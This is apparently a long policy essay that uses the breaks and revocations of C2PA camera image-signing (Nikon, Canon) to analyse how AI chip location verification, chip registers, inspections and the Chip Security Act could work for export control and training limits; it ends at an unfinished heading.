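An inspector who watches signed footage from another country has the same problem as a picture editor, because the data centre's owner controls what is in front of the lens. The camera might be facing a screen, or a row of servers with no working chips inside. A depth check could expose the screen but not the servers, which have the same shape as working ones.

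Even so, a fixed surveillance camera should be harder to fool than a photographer's camera. Liu and colleagues explain that recapture works because viewers see the scene only from the position the photographer chose. Inspectors who install a camera can choose its position, examine the room beforehand, and return later to check whether it still matches the video. If the camera records continuously, the owner also has to make any substitution on camera or explain a gap in the recording. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, and note that security cameras are already standard in data centres.

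A video inspection, in which the owner does the filming, lacks these advantages. An inspector could compensate by making unpredictable requests during a live call, such as asking the owner to open a particular server and show a chip's serial number. Some face-recognition systems similarly ask users to perform randomly chosen actions, to guard against printed photographs. The inspector would also need to trust the camera's signature, because software might otherwise generate the video.

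Baker and colleagues class cameras as a supplement, along with other measures that are very limited in scope or that a determined owner could get around. A video of a server doesn't show what its chips are computing. But methods that examine the computation often need someone to watch the building. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring forces all traffic through their device, without trying to solve how to do that monitoring. If the owner ran an extra cable out of the building, every hash in the verifier's records could still be correct, so someone would have to inspect the site to find the cable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends a follow-up investigation whenever there is reason to suspect a violation.

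## How is a break discovered, and can trust then be withdrawn?

An investigation begins only when somebody suspects a flaw, and with cameras that suspicion came from outside the companies. ElcomSoft and Adam Horshack worked on cameras that anyone could buy, found ways to make forgeries pass as originals, and published their results. An AI chip costs far more than a camera, and a government that found a flaw in one might prefer to keep it secret. Once a flaw is known, somebody still has to get every verifier to stop trusting the affected devices, as Nikon tried to do in 2025, largely without success.

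### How outsiders found the camera flaws

Horshack used two Z6III bodies, one with a Nikon certificate and one without. The camera cost $2,697 at the time, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), so the pair cost about $5,400. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) noted that Nikon still called the signing feature a beta, or trial version, so few newsrooms can have depended on it. heise online's *Photo news* also said that forgers had probably done little damage, because hardly anyone used C2PA yet.

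Canon's system went much longer without a published break, with eight years between its first kit and ElcomSoft's announcement. During that time, an editor could not have known whether the system was secure or somebody had secretly broken it. A lack of published attacks is good evidence that a system is secure only if capable people have tried to break it and would have reported a success.

Publication can help forgers too. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Horshack planned to release the conversion program he had written for his demonstration, which he said had harmless uses such as adding composition grids. In *Content Inauthentication*, the photography writer Thom Hogan said that in Nikon's place he would have immediately put Horshack under a non-disclosure agreement and had him test the coming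 fix and look for other faults. Nikon would have gained a skilled tester, but newsrooms would have learned of any further fault only when Nikon chose to tell them, and would have kept trusting its signatures until then.

### What Canon's security certificate covered

Canon's system had passed an official evaluation three years before ElcomSoft broke it. The evaluation followed the Common Criteria, an international standard under which a laboratory tests a product against a document listing the threats it should resist. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) issued the certificate. According to IPA's *Certification Report* (2007), the certificate covered one camera, the EOS-1D Mark III, with its smart card and two computer programs. The assurance level was EAL2, the second lowest of seven. The laboratory repeated Canon's own 37 tests, devised another 11, and got the expected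 result every time.

Canon's document listed five threats, and in each of them the attacker has "no advanced technical knowledge". The main forgery threat was such a person altering a picture between the camera and the checking software. None of the five involved extracting the camera's own key. ElcomSoft's researchers had plenty of technical knowledge and targeted that key, so their attack was outside what the evaluation covered. IPA revoked the certificate on 1 July 2011, about seven months after ElcomSoft's announcement.

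The certificate was accurate, but a picture editor who knew only that Canon had one would have expected it to cover much more than it did. A regulator who didn't know that Intel excludes physical attacks could make the same mistake. To be useful, a certificate for a governed AI chip would have to cover attacks by someone who owns the chip, has a laboratory and years of access, and may have government funding.

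### Who could test an AI chip?

A regulator can't count on university researchers being able to get hold of the next governed chip. If an AI chip costs $30,000, the eight in a server cost $240,000, and a laboratory that opens chips will ruin some of them. A chip in a flexHEG enclosure would wipe its keys during a failed attempt to open it. Researchers can rent chips, as Tee and Happel did for their fingerprinting experiment, but a cloud company will not let its customers take a server apart. TEE.fail showed that a university team can find serious hardware flaws on a small budget, but that team had physical access to ordinary servers.

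The regulator could give chips to testers. Baker and colleagues call for red teaming, in which skilled people try to defeat a system on behalf of those who rely on it. They suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or a contest run by the American standards agency NIST could do this. They also want a way to scan a finished chip to check that its circuits match the published design. Such a scan could reveal a backdoor that someone added during manufacture, but they list the method as an unsolved research problem.

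Testing has to include people who are trying to cheat. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from a data centre's power use and similar measurements, but only in data centres where nobody was hiding anything. No one has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work, which is the case a regulator would care about.

A person who finds a flaw in a camera can gain a reputation by publishing it. If a state has promised to limit its AI training and finds a flaw in the chips that enforce the promise, it gains more by using the flaw in secret. The other state in the agreement might also keep quiet if the flaw let it spy on its rival's data centres. Smugglers could pay for flaws too. If a barred buyer pays 50% over the normal price, a flaw that frees 10,000 chips is worth up to $150 million, compared with the $560,000 that hackers earned for Pixel exploits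 at Pwn2Own. Many researchers would still choose legal money and public credit, but a lack of published attacks would be weaker evidence of safety for AI chips than for cameras.

### Looking for tampering by sample

Inspectors can also look for breaks themselves. If 1% of a large stock has been tampered with, the chance of finding a bad chip among 300 random ones is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, but only if the inspector never misses one. If the inspector recognises a bad chip with probability d, the 0.99 becomes 1 − 0.01 × d, and the results change quickly:

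| Chance of recognising a tampered chip | Chance that 300 examinations find one | Examinations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

If an attack leaves no trace, d is zero and no number of inspections is enough. TEE.fail did not require opening the processor, so an inspector may find little evidence of the attack on it afterwards.

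Sampling many chips does not help to find a design flaw, because every chip of the type has it. One chip is enough, but the examiner has to recognise a fault that nobody has described before. The laboratory that evaluated Canon's system had the camera, the documents and ten months, and did not find the flaw that ElcomSoft found.

### Nikon's attempt to withdraw trust

Nikon suspended its signing service in early September 2025 and stopped issuing new certificates. PetaPixel reported that cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing as long as their owners kept them off Nikon's cloud service. If a photographer connected, the service removed the certificate. Photographers who used their cameras normally therefore lost their certificates, while anyone who wanted to forge pictures and knew to stay offline could keep signing.

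Later that month, Nikon wrote to registered users that it was invalidating every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. This invalidated genuine pictures along with the forgeries, because a verifier can't tell them apart by their signatures. When a key is stolen on a known date, a verifier can still accept pictures with a reliable time-stamp from before the theft. But the Z6III had the fault from the day the service started, so no pictures signed under the service predated it.

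A revocation works only if verifiers check for it. C2PA's standard software included code to check for revoked certificates, but the available checking tools did not run it unless the user changed a setting. Horshack's forged pictures passed unless he forced the check, and he asked the developers of one widely available tool to run it by default. According to heise online, Nikon switched off its own online checking for all its cameras, while other sites continued to accept the forgeries. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could.

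heise online proposed that C2PA's members test one another's new firmware for such gaps, even if that delays a product. It is a sensible idea for a fault like Nikon's, which a rival's engineers might well have thought to try. It would also require competitors to show each other unreleased products.

The service does not appear to have returned, so a feature that photographers could use for about a week has been off for more than a year. The service was still unavailable on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon released new Z6III firmware in October, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) include fixes for overexposed pictures and autofocus and nothing about C2PA.

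### The 2026 analysis of C2PA

The unchecked certificates were part of a wider problem. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* in April 2026, and they describe it as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency. They examined the specification, several checking tools and the conformance programme. They also used formal methods, which involve describing a protocol mathematically and searching for sequences of events that would defeat its goals.

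Golaszewski and colleagues found that the C2PA standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, to protect privacy. The only method it permits is for the verifier to ask an online service about a particular certificate, which reveals to whoever runs the service that somebody is looking at a picture from that camera. They point out that a verifier could instead download the whole list of revoked certificates and search it privately, but C2PA forbids such lists. They date the revocation of the certificate behind Horshack's pug picture to November 2025, two months after Nikon's email. In their tests, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Both had passed C2PA's conformance programme, and neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

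Time-stamps have a different weakness. Someone can remove a time-stamp and attach another, because it covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to it. The researchers did this to a test image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's checking site displayed the altered date without a warning. An honest time-stamping service supplies only the current time, so a replacement from one would make an old picture look recent. Someone could use this to pass off a photo of last year's flood as today's. Apple's first time token avoids this weakness because it is part of the signed data.

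The Pixel 10 Pro had a similar gap because Google left the satellite-navigation position out of the part of the file that the signature protects. C2PA allows such exclusions so that photographers can later remove private details. The researchers changed the position in one picture, and a conforming tool showed the false location without detecting the change. They recommend protecting the whole file and using extra signatures to record what a photographer has removed.

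Verifiers can accept a forgery whose certificate has been revoked, and they can also reject an authentic file. A picture from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later because its certificate had expired, although nobody had changed the picture. American law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so an unaltered record could fail verification while they are still required to keep it.

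The conformance programme is meant to prevent some of this. C2PA says it helps ensure that products with its badge handle authenticity data accurately, and Young and colleagues describe it as verifying that products and certificate authorities follow the specification. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme relied largely on what companies reported about themselves, did not examine products' source code or behaviour, and set no security requirements for checking tools. The contradictory verdicts on the pug picture support at least their finding about checking tools.

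Some of the failures the researchers report concern goals that C2PA doesn't claim to meet. C2PA claims only that a verifier can detect changes to the record and to the protected parts of the file. The researchers added three goals that they consider essential: agreement on the time, consistency between verifiers, and protection of the entire file. Failures of revocation, however, also defeat the goals C2PA does claim to meet, because whoever holds a compromised key can sign any record and any picture.

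According to Golaszewski and colleagues, Google has since adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of the standard, in January 2026. Version 2.4, in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. They have no complaint about the underlying cryptography, which they call "battle tested", but they find fault with how the standard uses it.

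### Withdrawing trust from a chip

A photograph can end up on any website, and each site chooses its own checking software. A regulator needs only one verifier and can have it check for withdrawn keys every time. The privacy argument for skipping this check mostly disappears, because the regulator has to know which chip is reporting anyway. The list would also be easy to handle, since a million withdrawn chips at 32 bytes each would take up 32 megabytes. An agreement between states would lose part of this advantage. Each government would want its own verifier, and two verifiers with different rules could give different results for the same chip, as Adobe's tool and Verifieddit did for a picture.

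Trust is also easier to withdraw when reports are recent. A camera signs a photograph once and people may rely on that signature for decades, whereas a regulator can check a chip every day. If the regulator removes a chip's key from the list, the chip fails its next check. This doesn't settle what to do about old reports on training runs. If researchers discover a flaw after a six-month run, every report from that run becomes doubtful, just as every picture from the Z6III did. The regulator might restore trust in those reports by repeating parts of the computation, if the developer has kept the checkpoints.

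A regulator can withdraw trust from a licensed chip by declining to issue its next licence. If licences last 90 days and owners renew them at evenly spread times, the average chip stops about 45 days after the decision and the last one after 90. Shorter licences reduce the delay but require honest owners to renew more often. Petrie's licensing block measures the work a chip does instead of time, so it has no such deadline. An idle chip would keep its unused allowance indefinitely, even after the regulator lost confidence in its owner.

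A data centre that does secret work may have no outside connection, so new firmware and new lists of withdrawn keys arrive only when someone carries them in. An owner who benefits from the old version can choose not to install them, much as a forger could keep a Z6III from connecting to Nikon's cloud. Under the flexHEG design, a chip stops working unless its firmware is updated regularly. That rule would close this gap, but it also creates the kind of power that makes governments fear a remote off-switch.

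The effect of withdrawing trust depends on the fault. If the fault is in firmware, the maker can repair it and the verifier can refuse reports from the old version, as Google does with unpatched phones. If someone has extracted a chip's key, they still have it after a firmware update, so the regulator has to cancel the key and give the chip a new one, or stop relying on that chip. If the fault is in the circuits, as with the Intel processors in TEE.fail, a new key is no safer than the old one.

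Nikon could cancel all its certificates without much disruption because it had been issuing them for about a week. A regulator that discovered a fault in the circuits of 100,000 chips would have to choose between stopping $3 billion worth of hardware, most of it probably in the hands of honest owners, and accepting reports that it knew somebody could forge. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing. They also describe a less drastic fallback of attaching separate monitoring devices to the cables between the existing chips, so that the verifier no longer has to trust the chips' own security. Those devices also need more research, and until they exist, the practical fallback is more inspectors.

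### Cryptography fixed in hardware

A break can also be in the mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether the weaknesses affect any particular camera or chip.

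The announcement also shows that finders may share a discovery with one government first. Anthropic says the companies consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. That may well be the responsible course, since it gives defenders time. But a treaty partner whose inspectors relied on an affected algorithm would have found out only after the US government did.

The two companies plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended. They can do that because most of their cryptography is in software. In Petrie's licensing block, Ansari explains, a circuit checks signatures using an elliptic-curve method called ECDSA, and the authority's public key is in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes when it makes the chip. The fixed key stops an owner from substituting another one and issuing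 licences at home. But the authority can't replace the key if a thief steals its secret half, or change the algorithm if somebody breaks it. In either case, the only complete remedy is a new chip, which would take years to design and bring into wide use.

Designers could prepare for this by building in several public keys, keeping the secret halves in different places, and giving each public key a fuse that can permanently disable it. Changing the algorithm is harder, because the chip must already contain the circuits for the replacement. Post-quantum signatures are also larger. A common ECDSA signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, takes 2,420. Each of the thousands of copies of Petrie's block would probably have to grow. A single guarantee processor would have more room and could run its cryptography as updatable firmware,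 but it would still need a fixed way to check that updates are genuine.

Apple takes a less demanding precaution by signing each finished picture with two algorithms, so a forger has to break both. This matters more for photographs than for most chip reports. If somebody breaks an algorithm in 2035, they can forge a signature that appears to date from 2026, and an archive that relies on that algorithm alone can't tell the forgery from a genuine signature. A regulator that recorded a chip's location reports in 2026 doesn't need to check their signatures again.

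## What does a missing signature tell the verifier?

A picture editor can check a signature, or whether Nikon has revoked the certificate behind it, only if the picture arrives with a record attached, and most pictures don't. Whether a missing signature is a reason to suspect a photograph of a collapsed bridge depends almost entirely on how many honest photographers sign their pictures.

### Why coverage has to be nearly complete

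Suppose an editor receives 1,000 pictures, 900 genuine and 100 fake, and no forger can get a fake signed. If 2% of the genuine pictures are signed, the other 882 arrive unsigned along with the 100 fakes. An unsigned picture then has a 100 in 982 chance of being fake, or 10.2%, compared with 10% for any picture before the editor checks for a signature. If 98% of the genuine pictures are signed, only 18 are unsigned, and the chance rises to 100 in 118, or 84.7%.

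| Honest pictures that arrive signed | Honest pictures that arrive unsigned | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 882 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 53% |
| 98% | 18 | 85% |

If s is the share of honest pictures that arrive signed, a missing signature multiplies the odds of a fake by

1 / (1 − s)

This factor is 1.02 at 2% coverage, 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 50 at 98%. Most of the benefit therefore comes when the last few honest photographers start to sign.

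Even at 98%, about 15% of the unsigned pictures would be honest. Many of those would probably come from people who have old phones or who switched signing off for their own safety. Young and colleagues want the industry to prevent viewers from discrediting authentic pictures that have no record. Viewers already make that kind of mistake. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* describes how, in March 2026, many people took authentic footage of Israel's prime minister for a fake.

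Signed pictures can be common from one source and rare from others. If a news agency gives its staff signing cameras and tells them to leave the feature on, it should ask why a staff photographer's picture is unsigned, but it can't infer anything from an unsigned picture taken by a passer-by. Courts may come to reason in the same way. Katz (2026) writes in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* that a missing record "proves little by itself" and matters only where the facts of a case suggest there should be one. Katz, who works for a company that builds provenance systems, compares this to the inference courts draw when someone fails to keep evidence they had a duty to preserve.

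### How many pictures have a record

For pictures in general, coverage is probably well below the 2% in the example. Goedecke reports in *C2PA only works if everything is signed* that FotoForensics, a public site for analysing pictures, finds C2PA records in about 600 of the 900,000 images it processes each year, or one in 1,500. Nearly all of the 600 came from AI tools. Visitors choose what to upload, so the sample is not representative, and Neal Krawetz, who runs the site, is a prominent critic of C2PA. But the true share would have to be 30 times the site's figure to reach 2%.

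Many photographs lack a signature because most cameras can't sign. Fstoppers lists popular models without the feature, including Canon's entry-level bodies, Nikon's Z5 and Z30, and Sony's a6000 series. Canon added signing to two expensive models in 2025, at first only for registered news agencies. Most people take photographs with phones or cheaper cameras, and Goedecke wrote in mid-2026 that the Pixel 10 was the only phone that signed by default. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds records mainly to pictures edited or generated with AI. Apple has since introduced Reference mode, but owners have to opt in.

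Many of the records that cameras create never reach a viewer, because social media companies re-encode uploaded pictures, which usually discards the record. According to Fstoppers, a picture on Instagram or X in April 2026 had no verifiable provenance, even if the photographer had signed it. In the formula, s is the share of honest pictures that arrive with the record intact. If 98% of honest pictures were signed but platforms stripped half of those signatures, s would be 49%, and a missing signature would only about double the odds of a fake.

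Keeping the records would cost the platforms money. Goedecke puts a record at tens or hundreds of kilobytes. If each record took 100 kilobytes, a platform that received a billion pictures a day would need another 100 terabytes of storage every day. Alternatively, an invisible watermark in the picture can carry an identifier, so that software can look up the record on a server after a platform has removed it from the file. Young and colleagues consider this combination of watermark and record promising, but Fstoppers describes its use so far as partial and dependent on the platform.

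Viewers also have to look for the signature. LinkedIn shows an icon on signed pictures, and readers generally have to notice such an icon and click on it to see a picture's history. Young and colleagues call for research into how people use these signals, so it is too early to say how many readers would notice a missing icon.

### Laws that require marks

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form, but it does nothing to make cameras sign their images. The Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply with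 the marking duty.

If AI pictures carry the marks, a missing mark suggests that a picture is honest. If 90 of the 100 fakes in the example were marked, only ten unmarked fakes would remain among the 900 honest pictures, so an unmarked picture would have about a 1% chance of being fake. But a forger can remove the mark, so the 90 would mostly be pictures whose makers never meant to deceive anyone. A mark still helps someone who receives an AI picture from a friend and wonders where it came from, so Goedecke seems too harsh in calling it pointless to sign only AI images. But it does little for an editor facing a deliberate forger, and it could make an unmarked forgery more believable. Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's law on the subject, warns that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer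 Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

California goes further than the EU because its law also covers cameras. The committee describes the state's plan as labelling all AI content "fake" and a significant portion of real content "real", and displaying the labels prominently. The duties on AI companies began on 2 August 2026. They first applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, but an amendment enacted on 30 September removed that threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must let users inspect the records, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) from Senator Josh Becker's office. Katz adds that platforms must stop stripping records that follow recognised standards.

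From 1 January 2028, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3*, in the version in force at the start of 2026, requires manufacturers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to embed, by default, a record giving the maker, the model and the time. The rule applies only as far as is technically feasible, and owners may turn the feature off. Under the California Legislature's *AB 853*, it covers only devices first produced for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028.

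Older devices will therefore keep coverage low for years. Suppose every phone sold from 2028 signed its pictures, and a quarter of the remaining older phones went out of use each year. It would take between 13 and 14 years for 98% of phones to sign, even if no owner switched the feature off.

### A register of chips

A regulator could be in a much better position than the editor, because it could know in advance which chips ought to respond, whereas nobody has a list of the photographs that should exist. Chips come from a small number of factories. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. Scher and Thiergart consider this supply chain narrow enough to monitor, which is one reason they would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. They would first locate the chips, through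 owners' declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keep watch on them. With such a register, the regulator can trace a missed check-in to a particular chip and its owner.

Honest chips will miss check-ins too. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips, and at any moment 1% of them are out of service because of repairs or network faults. On a given day 1,000 honest chips would be silent, and 500 smuggled ones would be hard to pick out. But honest outages end. If they last three days on average and end at random, the chance that a current outage is already more than 30 days old is

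e^(−30/3)

or about 1 in 22,000. After a month, nearly all the chips still silent would be the smuggled 500 and any that had broken down for good, which the regulator could require owners to hand in. The editor can't improve the odds by waiting, because an unsigned picture stays unsigned.

Waiting gives the smuggler a month's head start, but the regulator may have little choice. Transformer describes the resources of BIS, the American export-control bureau, as extremely constrained, so it could not investigate a thousand chips a day for missing signatures. Investigators also can't learn where a chip has gone from a missing signature. If the smuggler has extracted the chip's key, they may be able to keep producing valid signatures, so the verifier would not notice anything missing.

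### Chips missing from the register

A regulator can't notice a missed check-in from a chip that was never registered. Owners could install a software ping test on chips they bought before the scheme began, but the regulator would first have to find those chips, and smuggled ones are the hardest to find. The estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled to China over 2024 and 2025 is rough, and CSET says the exact volume is unknown. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reported that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments through South-East Asia.

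The number of AI chips in service worldwide is also uncertain, because no public register lists them. 450,000 chips would be 4.5% of a total of 10 million, the figure Shavit used to estimate how many inspections would be needed, and just over 2% of 20 million. Both totals are assumptions, but under either one, a register of every lawfully sold chip could still miss a few per cent of the world's stock.

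Chips designed by Chinese companies are a separate gap, because an American export rule would not register them. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. If so, chips can reach the wrong buyer even when the supply chain runs through one factory, if that factory doesn't know who its customer is. As Chinese factories improve, more of these chips will be made in China, where the United States can't count them. An agreement that included China could cover those factories, but only if China let inspectors in.

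Some honest owners will deliberately keep their chips offline, so the chips won't answer ping tests. A military laboratory might do this, or a company protecting a valuable model from theft. The regulator would have to exempt such sites from the tests, which would give smugglers a reason to falsely record chips as being there. Listing the exempt sites and their chips in advance, and inspecting them at random, would limit this abuse.

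### One forged picture or one missing chip

A single forgery can do serious harm, and a verification system that exposes 99 out of 100 may still miss the one that decides an election. Katz recounts that two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fabricated recording appeared to catch a leading candidate discussing how to rig the vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a multinational company's Hong Kong office that lost $25.6 million after a video call in which everyone but the victim was fake.

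A single missing chip adds very little computing power. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 32,000 such chips working for 90 days, and one chip would contribute about 0.003% of the total. For a limit on the size of training runs, the regulator therefore needs to know whether the unverified chips add up to a violation. Scher and Thiergart propose that a data centre show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for one. In symbols, the regulator can accept the gap if

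U × r × t < L

where U is the number of unverified chips, r is the number of operations each performs per second, t is the time available in seconds, and L is the limit. With the figures above, U could be as high as 32,000 if t is 90 days, but only about 7,900 if t is a year.

That tolerance will shrink as training methods improve. If the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model halved each year, the regulator would have to halve L each year too, and after three years the tolerance would fall from 32,000 chips to 4,000. The regulator also couldn't ignore small sites, because a developer could split a run among them.

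The chips already smuggled are a more immediate problem, because 450,000 is about 14 times 32,000. Those chips are presumably spread among many buyers, and some are less powerful than an H100, so they could not simply be added together. Even so, a limit on training in China could not cover only new chips. Inspectors would also have to account for much of the existing stock, or find other evidence that nobody had assembled enough of it for a prohibited run.

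The existing stock of chips is less of an obstacle for an export control, because each additional chip the regulator keeps out of China reduces the computing power available there. Gaps would matter much more for a ban on running a particular model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a few unregistered servers might be enough to run a stolen one.

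## Who wants the mechanism to work, and who pays for it?

A photojournalist voluntarily signs a picture of a collapsed bridge in order to be believed, and needs only a suitable camera, a certificate and some time to register. A forger with the same camera also wants to be believed, but only the photojournalist benefits if the camera is hard to fool, because each forgery that passes makes people trust genuine signatures less.

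A location check on an AI chip mostly benefits someone other than the chip's owner. A data-centre company in Malaysia already knows where its chips are and gains nothing directly from proving it to an American official. Whether it cooperates depends on what it gets in return and what it would lose by refusing.

### What chip owners get for reporting

The most obvious reward is permission to buy more chips. In November 2026 BIS, the export-control bureau, issued rules requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Richard Rudometkin, an executive at an Illinois reseller with a base in Malaysia, complained to Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. But he said his company would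 adopt NVIDIA's location tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approved, which is much the same reason a photojournalist registers a camera.

Some chip owners will track their chips without being rewarded for it. Google already tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centres for security, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Here Google is both the owner and the verifier, so nobody has a motive to cheat.

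For an owner tempted to sell chips to a barred buyer, the threat of losing future supplies may matter more than any reward. Let G be the extra profit from diverting a chip, c the cost of defeating the mechanism, p the chance of getting caught and F the penalty per chip. Diversion pays if

G − c > p × F

Suppose a barred buyer pays $15,000 above the normal price for a chip, defeating the mechanism costs $1,100, and the chance of getting caught is 20%. The penalty has to exceed $69,500 per chip to remove the expected profit. A cloud company that expects to buy chips for another decade could easily lose that much if its supplier cut it off. A shell company that exists to buy one shipment has no future purchases to lose, and its money may be gone before an investigator arrives. The same location check can therefore deter an established company but have little effect on a smuggling ring.

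### What the maker earns

Camera makers sell image signing to people who want it to work. When Adam Horshack broke Nikon's system, Nikon lost a feature it had advertised. Chip makers' customers give them much less reason to build a strong location check. A buyer who plans to resell chips in China would prefer a check that is easy to defeat, and few honest buyers would pay extra for a strong one.

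NVIDIA is also paid when it first sells a chip, wherever the chip goes afterwards. At $30,000 each, the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled to China over 2024 and 2025 would have brought in $13.5 billion. NVIDIA would lose less than that by stopping smuggling, because when chips are scarce, lawful buyers would have bought most of them. A company that helped smugglers would also risk prosecution. Even so, no camera company has a comparable sum at stake in whether its signatures can be forged.

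In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes the company has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China. The committee was particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under US investigation over smuggling. Huang wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that NVIDIA was still looking into it. Megaspeed says the reports about it lack verifiable evidence. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), senators also questioned Huang about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. A seller is badly placed to be the only judge of its own customers, whatever the investigations find.

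Makers of cameras and chips also judge their own products' security. Canon chose which threats its official evaluation would consider, and C2PA's conformance programme relied largely on what companies reported about themselves. NVIDIA runs the service that determines whether its chips pass their integrity check. The conflict of interest is almost the same for chips as for cameras, but the chip maker's customers do less to correct it.

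### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to change these incentives by law is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). A bipartisan group of eight House members followed with a House bill on 15 May, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

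The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to start requiring location verification on exported AI chips. A draft revision from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended this to a year and listed several acceptable methods:

| Method in the July 2025 draft | Who vouches for the chip's location |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | The auditor |
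| Periodic certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips | The company that controls them |
| Ping test against a trusted landmark server | The server's operator, relying on the chip's key |
| Any other method Commerce finds reliable enough | Depends on the method |

Certification by the company in control looks the weakest, since the party under suspicion supplies the evidence. The draft limits it to companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries, which American courts can reach and which would probably lose a great deal if they lied. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and Commerce could address it in its regulations.

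The draft also requires anyone with an export licence to tell BIS promptly if they get credible information that a chip has moved, changed hands or been tampered with. On its own, this duty gives companies a reason not to look, because they have to report only what they find out. Compulsory location checks make the duty much harder to avoid.

The clause on kill switches is narrow. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it working outside a permitted area. The draft states that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require either feature, or location verification built into the hardware, but it does not forbid Commerce to seek them under another power. The revision also appears to delete an instruction to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function, which would have kept disabling them under consideration.

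The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on his website, reports that the committee advanced it and two related bills with significant bipartisan support. The wording Rehman quotes from this version calls for reliable verification, as far as practicable, of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". A ping test suits this purpose because it can rule out a distant country without finding the exact building.

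In July 2026, Senate leaders put all three bills into an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of passing, but as of 5 December 2026 it is not law.

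### Is tracking "potentially infeasible"?

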